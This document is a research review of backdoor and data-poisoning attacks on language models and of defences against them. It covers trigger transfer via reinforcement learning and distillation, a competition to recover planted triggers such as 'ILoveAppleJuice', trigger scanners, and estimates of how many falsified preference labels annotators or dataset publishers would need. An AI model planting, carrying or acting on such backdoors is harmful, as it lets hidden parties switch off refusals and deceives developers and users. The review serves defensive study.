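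The backdoor also worked on kinds of harm outside the main tests, including harmful tasks for AI agents and malicious code. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it succeeded on 82% of those requests, compared with 39% for a backdoor planted with 200 examples in supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning ties a backdoor to the particular answers the model imitates, whereas reinforcement learning amplifies many kinds of harmful behaviour. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised attack also used a different trigger, a single word.

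Longer reasoning gave no protection either. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 83% of requests when the reasoning was under 500 tokens and on 87% when it exceeded 1,500.

These results are compatible with Sanderson and colleagues' claim about preference labels. When a program checks the outputs, an attacker has no preference labels to falsify. Guo and colleagues instead controlled some of the prompts, which every form of reinforcement learning needs. A developer who replaces annotators with a program therefore has less reason to worry about flipped labels, but still has to know where the prompts came from.

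### A teacher in place of the annotator

Distillation trains a "student" model to behave like a "teacher" model, which is often larger or better trained. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher rates every token in them. The feedback on a token is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to that token, following what the student has written so far. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher finds it more probable than the student does. Developers have begun to use this method to teach students to refuse harmful requests. It needs prompts but no labels or example answers.

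A teacher with a backdoor can pass it on through the same feedback. Suppose the prompt contains a trigger and the student begins a refusal with a word it gives a 90% probability. The teacher, reacting to the trigger, gives that word 1%. The feedback is $\log(0.01/0.9)$, or −4.5, which strongly discourages the refusal. If the student instead began a compliant answer with a word it gives 2% and the teacher gives 90%, the feedback would be +3.8.

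Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models. They first trained teachers with 3 and 7 billion parameters to comply after the word SUDO and refuse otherwise. The teachers gave harmful answers to 88% and 94% of triggered requests, and to 4% and 1% of clean ones. The students were ordinary versions of the models without a backdoor. They trained on 1,000 prompts from harmless-base, without its answers or labels, plus 10 to 100 prompts containing SUDO. Luo and colleagues report these as poisoning rates of 1% to 10%, relative to the clean prompts.

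After eight passes through the data, they measured the share of harmful answers on five collections of harmful requests. The table gives the average success rate with the trigger.

| Teacher and student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 98.4% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 52.3% |

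Before distillation, the 3-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to 33% of harmful requests that did not contain the trigger. Afterwards, it did so less than 5% of the time. An ordinary safety test would therefore have shown a clear improvement, even though the model had just acquired a backdoor.

The rates are a better measure of lost refusals than of useful help. In one printed sample, for example, the student treats SUDO as an acronym and invents a nonsensical method for selling stolen goods.

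More training could make up for a small number of triggered prompts. With only ten such prompts, the success rate in the 3B-to-3B pair rose from almost zero after eight passes to 67% after sixteen. Total exposure to the trigger does not fully explain this. Ten triggered prompts used twelve times each produced a success rate of 44.7%, but thirty used four times each, also 120 exposures, produced only 2.2%.

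Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to a method developers use to save computation, which gives the student direct feedback only on the word it wrote or on the few words to which it gives the highest probability (16 in these runs). A compliant opening that is not among them is not directly reinforced until other changes have made it more likely. In the 3B-to-3B pair, the student's and teacher's preferred words began to match more often at about the time the backdoor emerged, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

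Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested whether a student has to write something harmful before it can learn the teacher's backdoor. They trained students on about 10,000 mostly ordinary prompts. When about 50 of these (0.5%) contained the trigger, the attack succeeded on 32% to 72% of harmful requests, depending on the models. The student still learned the backdoor when they removed all its harmful answers before the teacher could rate them. This differs from PPO, where a shortage of harmful answers gave some protection. In distillation, the teacher can discourage a refusal one word at a time, even if the student never completes a harmful answer.

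### When copying answers is safer

Older forms of distillation train the student on answers the teacher has written. Fu, Zheng and colleagues found that when 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack had a success rate of 57% with this method in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 89% with on-policy distillation.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, reported a much lower figure. Their teacher models had a backdoor that made them refuse harmless requests, the opposite of a jailbreak. Students that copied the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests. The rate reached up to 85.5% when students were instead trained on ordinary prompts to match the teachers' probabilities for every possible next word.

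The training prompts probably explain why the two studies got different results for copied answers. Fu, Zheng and colleagues included triggered prompts, so some of the teacher's written answers were harmful and the student imitated them. Mansurov and colleagues gave their students no examples of the backdoor. Written answers to clean prompts contain little information about a behaviour that appears only with the trigger, but the teacher's full probabilities evidently contain more.

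### Attempts to block the transfer

Luo and colleagues tried capping the teacher's feedback so that it could not very strongly encourage or discourage any single word. This "Lazy Defense" does not require knowing the trigger. With 50 triggered prompts, the attack's success rate in the 3B-to-1.5B pair was 20% after sixteen passes, compared with 96% under the standard method. But in the 3B-to-3B pair, it had reached 70% after twelve passes, about the same as without the cap. The defence delays the attack, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell when it has stopped working.

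A defence that checks whether the trigger changes the teacher's predictions did better. Fu, Zheng and colleagues replaced uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and compared the teacher's predictions for the two versions. When the predictions differed too much, they trained the student on those for the reworded prompt. With the trigger in 2% of the prompts, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 89% to 15%. The defence was designed for triggers that are uncommon words, so it might miss a trigger made of common words. Stricter settings also weakened the student's general abilities. At the setting that gave 15%, the student scored 71% on an instruction-following test, compared with 78% at the loosest setting, where the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time.

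## Searching a trained model for its trigger

The synonym defence that Fu, Zheng and colleagues tested works while a student model is still training. A developer who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor must either find the trigger or disable the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Researchers can often find a string that makes a poisoned model comply with harmful requests, but it is often not the one the attacker planted. No search so far can show that a model has no backdoor.

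### A competition to find five triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security. The organisers, two of whom wrote the SUDO study, used that study's method to poison five LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters each. They gave each model a different trigger and poisoned 25% of its training data, about 10,500 of 42,000 preference pairs.

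For each model, a team had to submit one string that made the answers as harmful as possible when it followed any prompt. As in the SUDO study, a clean reward model scored each answer against the prompt without the added string. If $M_j$ is the $j$-th model and $t_j$ the string proposed for it, the score was

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} r\big(x,\, M_j(x + t_j)\big)$$

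where $D$ is a private set of about 2,300 test prompts. A lower score is better for the team. The rules barred strings that contained instructions of their own, as well as strings that always produced the same harmful sentence.

Each string had to be between 5 and 15 tokens long. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token strings and $4 \times 10^{67}$ possible fifteen-token strings. Even at a billion strings per second, trying every five-token string would take about a million years.

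### Looking for the tokens that moved

The winning team, TML, narrowed the search by looking at how training had changed each token's embedding, the vector of 4,096 numbers that a model looks up when it reads the token. Training changes an embedding mainly when its token occurs in the data. The pieces of a trigger may be rare in ordinary text, but they occurred in a quarter of the training prompts, so TML expected their embeddings to have moved unusually far.

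Common words move too, but all five models started from the same base model and trained on the same conversations. A common word should therefore end up in roughly the same place in each, and comparing two models cancels most of its movement. For token $i$ in models $r$ and $s$, TML measured the distance

$$d_i(r, s) = \big\| v_i^{(r)} - v_i^{(s)} \big\|$$

where $v_i$ is the token's embedding. The distance should be large for tokens from either model's trigger. To find those that belonged to model $r$, the team compared it with each of the other four models, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distance each time, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. A piece of model $r$'s trigger should be on every list, whereas a piece of another model's trigger should stand out on only one.

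This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for model 1. There are about 39 million possible five-token strings with 33 candidates and about 916 million with 62, few enough to make a search feasible. TML started from a random string, replaced one token at a time and kept each change that lowered the average reward.

Kryštof Mitka, who came second, also looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. In model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, so he guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. The six pieces can be arranged in 720 orders. To avoid generating and scoring answers for each one, Mitka compared the models' internal representations of the whole string and preferred the orders for which these differed most.

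The third-placed team, Cod, searched for strings that made the opening words of known harmful answers more probable. This is quicker than generating full answers and scoring them with the reward model. Cod used a genetic algorithm that kept the five best strings at a time, repeatedly swapped or shuffled their tokens, and improved them with gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the output.

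### Results

The table gives the average reward for each model on the private test set.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
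| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

TML's strings caused 91% of the drop that the planted triggers did. The whole shortfall came from model 1, and on the other four models combined, TML's strings did slightly better than the planted triggers. Mitka recovered model 4's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. For model 5 he submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", missing only the final exclamation mark.

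The other results were much more uneven. Of the 12 valid submissions, seven had a total below zero. Four teams found no string that brought any model's average below zero, although all five models had strong backdoors.

Rando and colleagues write that only one submitted string, TML's for model 4, drew worse answers than the planted trigger. Their leaderboard shows a second such string, also for model 4, from a team that scored −6.0. They describe the planted triggers as a strong upper bound on a model's bad behaviour, but both strings exceeded it.

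### A working string may not be the trigger

TML's string for model 4 shares no token with "ILoveAppleJuice". TML found it with a variant of its method that did not use the embedding comparison. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse every harmful request in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to find tokens that would make this refusal less likely, then searched among them. This kind of search can return any string that stops the refusal, whether or not it is the attacker's trigger.

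The same thing happened on a larger scale with Model 1. Six teams pushed its average below −5 with strings that look nothing like its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata". In the organisers' own trial, random strings lowered its average from 2.8 to −0.5. With so much poison, the model may have learned to respond to any odd text at the end of a prompt, or the teams may have found jailbreaks that would work without poisoning. The contest could not distinguish between these explanations because it included no unpoisoned model on which to run the same searches.

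*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) suggests how strings unrelated to the trigger can have the same effect. In poisoned versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful answers. The trigger made the models' internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, so another string that causes the same shift could work equally well.

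Reese and colleagues report that even without an attacker, models develop "natural trojans" when they learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, and that outsiders can potentially exploit these much as they would a planted trigger.

Finding a working string does not prove that anyone poisoned the model. If someone did, the planted trigger may still work after the developer trains the model to refuse when that string appears. The developer also learns little from a search that finds nothing, since four teams found nothing in five models that were all poisoned.

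### What the teams had that a developer would lack

The embedding comparison depends on sister models with the same starting point, the same clean data and different triggers. Developers rarely have such models, and making one is hard. If a developer trains a second model on the same suspect data, the trigger's tokens move in both models and the comparison cancels out that movement. A second model trained on data known to be clean would work better, but a developer with enough clean data could use that model instead. Comparing the suspect model with its original base model removes the need for a sister model, but the movement of common words no longer cancels out.

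The poisoning rate was also 25%, five times the rate at which the SUDO backdoor first appeared. At 5%, each piece of the trigger would occur in about 2,100 training prompts instead of 10,500, so its embedding would probably move less. Rando and colleagues leave lower rates to future work.

The teams also knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did, where the trigger went and roughly how long it was. The hint about readable English helped Mitka complete a trigger. Cod's approach comes closest to a developer's position because it didn't require comparing embeddings. It needed only harmful answers to aim for, which the team took from one of the earlier SUDO models. It found effective strings for four of the five models, but all were weaker than the planted triggers.

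### Searches without sister models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, removed the need for comparison models by using a model's memory of its training data. Their scanner gives the suspect model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then ranks each candidate string $t$ by a loss averaged over a set of test prompts $x$:

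$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(t,x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(t,x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(t,x)\big]$$

The three terms measure common effects of a trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes unusually predictable. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner then checks whether the ten candidates with the lowest loss change the model's answers.

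Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hateful phrase after the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code, but one of these triggers did not resemble the planted one. An approximate match to the planted trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

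The study did not test a jailbreak backdoor, and the scanner might do worse on one. It prompted the hateful-phrase models with simple harmless questions, and a jailbreak trigger may hardly change the answers to those. A developer would have to use harmful requests instead, which means guessing what the backdoor does. The final check already depends on such a guess, since Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of answers to detect the hateful phrase and ran a security scanner to detect the insecure code. They also tested only backdoors from supervised fine-tuning. PPO does not train a model to reproduce its prompts, so a trigger that appeared only in PPO prompts might not leak in this way.

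Triggers that are a subject or tone rather than a fixed phrase are also difficult to search for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Because the test used a single sampling setting, it was not a full trial of the scanner, but it is evidence against relying on free generation alone.

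Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, studied the case closest to SUDO. They used supervised fine-tuning to plant backdoors that suppress refusal in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has no access to the training data but knows the attacker's aim. They consider the latter assumption unavoidable because a model contains endless harmless "backdoors", such as switching to Spanish when prompted to.

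| Search method | How often it recovered the planted trigger |
|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string that stops refusals | 0% |
| The same, also rewarding a change in the model's internal representation of refusal | 0% |
| Scan of single tokens that also measures their effect on the weights behind refusal | 42% |

The gradient searches found generic jailbreaks, as TML's probably had on model 4. The better method relies on a guess that a jailbreak only makes refusal less likely, while a planted trigger disconnects the refusal from the weights that normally produce it. It still missed more than half of the triggers, and a scan of single tokens would be much harder to extend to long phrases.

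Hughes and colleagues also added each candidate token to harmful prompts and counted the harmful answers. The planted trigger usually ranked high, but many other tokens also led to harmful answers, and in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model the trigger ranked only in the middle. The candidates included a prepared dictionary of triggers, which a real defender might not have.

Noticing that something was wrong with the poisoned models was easier than finding the trigger. They were significantly more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their TruthfulQA scores ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of cleanly fine-tuned models. These signs could justify rejecting a model even if nobody finds the trigger. But Hughes and colleagues consider such crude backdoors unrealistic, because a model this badly damaged would probably never be deployed.

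Searches work better when few other strings cause the planted behaviour. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested backdoors that make a model write overly long summaries. Its search method recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 for a simpler method. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a search has to exclude words that naturally lead to the target response. A developer can list such words for a narrow task, but for a trigger that turns off refusal, the list would have to include every ordinary jailbreak.

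Triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, may need a different kind of search. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to the model's internals that produce the planted action, then interpreted those changes to infer what the trigger was about. They identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed to do so in more realistic settings.

The hardest public test came in February 2026, when the trading firm Jane Street invited people to find backdoors in three language models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, these were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and participants had the full weights and access to the models' internal activity. By the firm's count, reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully identified the backdoor in one of the large models, and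 nobody did in the other two. About 15 solved a smaller warm-up model, which was supposed to react to the first 15 digits of pi but often reacted to any mention of pi. The low success rate may partly reflect the cost of running such large models, but a developer would face that cost too.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A developer who cannot find the trigger might still be able to block its effect. One approach is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector $v$ to the numbers passing through the model while it runs:

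$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at some layer and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $v$ points away from the planted behaviour, steering might suppress it without retraining.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to stop the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering them along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents. Building this direction requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it worked no better than random directions. The comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts what a model writes, and so may also stop the backdoor. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a defender would not know the trigger.

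Harabor and colleagues also found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. The damage to written answers sometimes didn't show up in multiple-choice tests, so a developer who ran only those tests could wrongly conclude that a broken model had been repaired.

An internal feature that detects a backdoor may not control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined triggers that make a model switch languages. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, could stop the switch.

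Attempts to remove backdoors permanently have reported better results, and they often involve planting another backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the observation that different triggers for the same task can cause very similar internal changes. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which can also suppress the unknown one. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim use a related idea, summarised by Antipov (2026) in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*. They plant different backdoors in several copies of the suspect model, look for components that all of them affect, suppress those components, and briefly retrain the model to restore its quality. The method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. But the attacks that Antipov lists made models change the content of their answers, refuse without reason or write dangerous code, and none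 of them is a universal jailbreak.

*BackFlush* (2026) reports that its best variant reduced attack success from 95–99% to below 1% for several types of trigger while preserving text quality. Another variant reached 1–4% but noticeably worsened the model's writing. *Plato's Form* (2026) removes weight changes that resemble those seen in earlier pairs of clean and backdoored models. The same pairs can be reused for many suspect models, but the defence presumably depends on how closely a new backdoor resembles the old ones.

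A developer who used such a treatment on an unknown backdoor could not measure its success this way. A test with the dummy trigger would show only that the dummy backdoor is gone.

Even knowing many of the triggers may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2026) compared a constant trigger with triggers that varied from prompt to prompt. The researchers used DPO to plant backdoors that undermined harmlessness, then retrained the models on triggered prompts with safe answers preferred. Backdoors with varied triggers were far harder to remove, even when the defender knew 1,000 of the triggers, as many as the attacker had used in the poisoned data. A search like the SaTML competition's, which looks for one string per model, would have found at most one of them.

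## Crowd workers, public datasets and user feedback: exposure and safeguards

Nobody can reliably find a trigger in a finished model, so developers have good reason to control its training data. Four kinds of outsiders commonly supply this data, and they differ in what they can falsify and how much of the data they can reach.

| Supplier | What it can change | Plausible reach | Closest experiment |
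|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The label, and in some projects the prompt | A few per cent of one preference dataset | Rando and Tramèr (prompt and label); Kusaka and colleagues (label only) |
| Publisher of an open dataset | Prompts, answers and labels | All of its own dataset | Baumgärtner and colleagues (whole pairs); Pathmanathan and colleagues (selected pairs) |
| User whose ratings a company collects | The prompt and the rating | Very little per account | Rando and Tramèr, loosely |
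| Contractor or customer who supplies fine-tuning data | Prompts and answers | All of its own batch | Souly and colleagues |

### How much each supplier would have to falsify

The SUDO backdoor appeared in the chat model when 5% of harmless-base was poisoned, or about 2,125 of 42,500 pairs. At roughly four pairs per conversation, a dishonest annotator would need about 530 conversations to produce that many. The 20 or so workers who produced most of Anthropic's data contributed about 4% each. If their share of harmless-base was the same, each produced about 1,700 of its pairs. One of them would have fallen a little short of 5%, but two together could have passed it.

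Sanderson and colleagues' results with DPO on the same dataset put the attack within reach of one prolific worker.

| Attack | Falsified pairs | Share of harmless-base | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, backdoor appears | About 2,125 | 5% | About 530 |
| DPO, 92.8% success | About 638 | 1.5% | About 160 |
| DPO with 23 poisoned supervised examples, 100% success | About 425 | 1% | About 106 |

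These counts assume that every pair offers a harmful answer to choose, and an annotator cannot write one. If the model answers harmfully with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance that exactly one of two answers is harmful is

$$2p(1-p)$$

If a model without safety training answers harmfully 30% of the time, 42% of comparisons will pair a harmful response with a harmless one, so collecting 2,125 such pairs takes about 5,060 comparisons. If the model answers harmfully 1% of the time, it takes about 107,000.

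That arithmetic favours companies that collect ratings from users, because users rate a model that already refuses most harmful requests. But these companies have many users, who write their own prompts. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data could become harder to curate if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chat users. With a limit of 200 prompts per account, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an attacker would need 11 accounts to contribute 2,125 prompts. OpenAI's own labellers ranked the answers, so its customers controlled only the prompts. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so it suits KTO, one of the methods in Baumann's workshop paper, better than the reward model in the SUDO experiment.

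The publisher of an open dataset can write the prompt, both answers and the label, so it doesn't have to wait for a model to produce a harmful answer. But it has to get developers to use the dataset, and they may mix it with others. In a collection of 350,000 pairs, 2,125 poisoned pairs are only 0.6%. An honest publisher could also release data that others have poisoned. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), for example, strangers on Reddit wrote the answers and cast the votes that determine the labels.

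A contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples needs the fewest poisoned ones. About 50 were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, regardless of the amount of clean data. The danger to others is more limited when a customer fine-tunes a private copy of a model, because the poison reaches them only if the customer lets them use that copy or the developer adds the customer's data to a shared model.

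### Annotators who cannot write prompts

The usual objection to the SUDO attack is that many annotators, like those in Kusaka and colleagues' analysis, only rank answers and cannot add a secret word to the prompts.

The objection does not apply to every project, because Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts before ranking, as chat users do. A trigger could also be something already in the prompt. Wan and colleagues used the name James Bond, and an annotator might flip labels only on prompts that mention a chosen name or subject.

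Despite that reply, the objection is largely right for annotators who only rank. If 425 of the 42,500 prompts mention the subject and the developer assigns prompts at random, an annotator who does 4% of the work sees about 17 of them, and other people label the rest. The SUDO trigger was powerful because every label attached to it was false. Here only 4% of the labels would be false, and the honest ones would easily outweigh them.

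It also supports having different people write the prompts and rank the answers, a precaution that Rando and Tramèr suggested but did not test. They note that Anthropic had not explored it because a single annotator per prompt already gave good results.

A rough calculation shows why the division should help. Let $b$ be the share of rankers who are working with the attacker and $e$ the rate at which honest rankers pick the wrong answer. If prompts go to rankers at random, the share of wrong labels on triggered prompts is

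$$b + (1-b)\,e$$

OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so 27% is a pessimistic guess for $e$, the error rate of honest labellers. If 4% of labellers were dishonest, about 30% of the labels on triggered prompts would be wrong. The reward model's preference would reverse only if more than 50% were wrong.

### Second opinions and limits

Repeated labelling works on the same principle, but the details matter. Suppose a developer keeps the prompt writer's own vote, adds two more and goes with the majority. The false label survives if either of the other two people also picks the wrong answer, which has a probability of

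$$1-(1-e)^2$$

At $e = 27\%$, 47% of the falsified labels would stand. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers only 63% of the time, and at the corresponding $e = 37\%$, 60% would stand, enough to reverse the preference after the trigger. Using three independent votes and excluding the writer's would reduce the share of wrong labels to 18% at $e = 27\%$. Honest people probably make fewer mistakes than this when one answer is a refusal and the other plainly complies, since much of their disagreement is about close calls. Even so, a developer who pays for additional votes would do well to exclude the writer's.

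It takes fewer second opinions to check each worker than to check each pair. If honest workers agree 73% of the time, a worker who falsifies every label will agree with an honest colleague 27% of the time. On a random sample of 50 pairs, that means about 14 agreements instead of 36 or 37. A worker who falsified 638 of 1,700 pairs would agree on about 28 of 50, a shortfall that chance would not often produce. With thousands of workers, some honest ones would also fail the check, so a low score should lead to a larger sample rather than dismissal. The check doesn't require knowing the trigger or reaching a verdict on any particular pair. These estimates come from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and they assume that the second labeller is independent of the first.

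The more poisoned data an attack requires, the more a cap on each contributor's submissions protects preference data. With a cap of 200 pairs per account, an attacker would need 11 accounts to submit 2,125 poisoned pairs and four to submit 638. The same cap provides almost no protection for supervised fine-tuning, where one account could supply the 50 examples an attack needs several times over. A cap's effectiveness also depends on whether the developer can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

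### Why a search for harmful text fails

The most obvious check, looking for harmful answers marked as preferred, would flag too many honest pairs for a reviewer to handle in harmless-base, which is meant to contain harmful text. If 43.7% of the honestly preferred answers are harmful, as in Chehbouni and colleagues' sample, a filter that caught all 2,125 poisoned pairs would also flag about 17,600 honest ones. Only about one in nine flagged pairs would be poisoned.

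The check fails because honest workers had no consistent standard to meet, but a developer can set one. Sanderson and colleagues' supervised data paired 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In such a dataset, any harmful request without a refusal is an error, whether or not the answer contains anything dangerous. At one minute per example, one person could read all 4,500 in 75 hours. A reviewer looking for missing refusals would also catch Tan and colleagues' "Sure" examples, except in the variant with harmless prompts.

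### Keeping the reward model's data separate

*Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, is the main experiment on a safeguard for preference data. Its attacks use no trigger. The attacker wants a chat model to mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The experiment covered 24 attacks, one for each combination of six subjects, two attitudes and two datasets.

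The researchers had a language model rewrite existing answers to include the name, then added preference pairs that marked the rewritten answer as better than an ordinary rejected one. Other pairs taught the reward model which attitude toward the name to prefer. They also added the rewritten answers with that attitude to the supervised fine-tuning data. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the chat model had 11 billion.

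The reinforcement learning step used best-of-N instead of PPO. The chat model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chat model was trained to imitate it. This was repeated three times.

| | Helpfulness part of HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 43,835 | 348,718 |
| Added preference pairs | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Added supervised answers | 1,000 (2.3%) | 2,000 (5.1%) |
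| Accuracy on honest pairs, clean reward model | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy on honest pairs, poisoned reward model | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Clean reward model prefers the planted answer to the original preferred one | 22% | 65% |
| Poisoned reward model does so | 88% | 90% |
| Successful attacks | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

An attack counted as successful if mentions with the intended attitude rose over the three rounds and reached at least 10% of replies. Ten of the twelve attempts to plant positive mentions ended with a rate above 93%. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and five of those attempts ended at 3% or less.

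In the HH-RLHF data, the results for Coca-Cola depended heavily on how often the model expressed the planted opinion after supervised fine-tuning. When the attack aimed for praise, 7.9% of replies praised the drink at that stage, and three rounds of best-of-N raised this to 99.9%. When it aimed for criticism, the rate rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. If every reply is equally likely to contain the planted opinion, the formula behind Pass@32 gives a 93% chance that at least one of the 32 replies contains the praise, and a 23% chance for the criticism. Best-of-N therefore has the same limitation as PPO, though sampling many replies reduces it. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies already contained what the attacker wanted.

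Baumgärtner and colleagues gave the poisoned chat models' replies to a clean reward model and recorded which ones it chose. After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round, it picked few replies with the planted name, although such replies were available. It chose them often only once most of the replies mentioned the name. The researchers conclude that developers should get the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised data.

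This was a simulation in which the researchers never trained a chat model on the clean reward model's choices. The later rounds therefore probably understate the protection, because a poisoned reward model had by then made the name much more common in the replies. On SHP, however, the protection may be weaker than the results suggest. The clean reward model there already preferred the planted answers to the originals 65% of the time, perhaps because a capable language model had rewritten them.

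Baumgärtner and colleagues also describe detection of the poisoned pairs as ineffective, but they did not run a detector. They inferred this from how closely the planted answers resemble the originals in meaning and wording. Their other measurements are less discouraging for defenders. In SHP, the vocabulary of the planted answers diverged from that of the preferred answers about three times as much as the vocabulary of the rejected answers did (KL divergence of 0.319 against 0.108). In HH-RLHF, it diverged nearly twice as much. All 2,000 pairs added to HH-RLHF also mentioned the same name. In a dataset of general questions, counting names would probably have exposed the attack, at least for a name that people seldom mention.

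### Whether separation would stop a trigger

With PPO, getting the supervised data and the reward model's data from separate sources would probably help. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor almost never worked when they poisoned only one of the two datasets, so a supplier who can reach only one is unlikely to succeed with this attack. Separate sources don't help if the same person contributes to both, and this protection doesn't apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model.

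A clean reward model could also penalize the planted names repeatedly, because they appeared in replies to ordinary prompts. A triggered reply appears in training only if the prompts include the trigger. When the prompts come from a clean source, the reward model never scores a triggered reply, so only general refusal training can weaken the backdoor. That was enough in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with clean PPO, but the attacker there had not tried to make the backdoor survive it.

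Finally, a developer who missed the poisoned data in *Best-of-Venom* could still have noticed the attack in the first few minutes of testing, because the chatbot would praise Coca-Cola in nearly every reply. Such brief testing would not expose a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

### Records and tests that span the stages

All of these measures require the developer to know who supplied each example. Provenance records do not prevent poisoning, but they let the developer enforce a cap, audit one worker, or remove a supplier's whole contribution and retrain. The records must exist before training begins because, as the policy researcher Banerjee observes, poisoned examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it.

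Records also make it easier to look for the trigger in the data rather than in the model. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that defenders can easily find artificial trigger words. This is most plausible when the developer can compare each contributor's prompts with everyone else's, since a phrase that appears in hundreds of one worker's prompts and nowhere else is highly suspicious. The developer can then add each suspicious phrase to harmful test requests, which is much faster than searching the model's entire vocabulary. The comparison would be less effective against triggers that vary from prompt to prompt, like those in *AdvBDGen*.

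In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in allied countries issued guidance on AI data security. It similarly recommends tracking where data comes from, and using checksums and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes. Signatures help detect tampering after a dataset is released, but they cannot show that a label was false when the annotator entered it or prevent a publisher from signing poisoned data.

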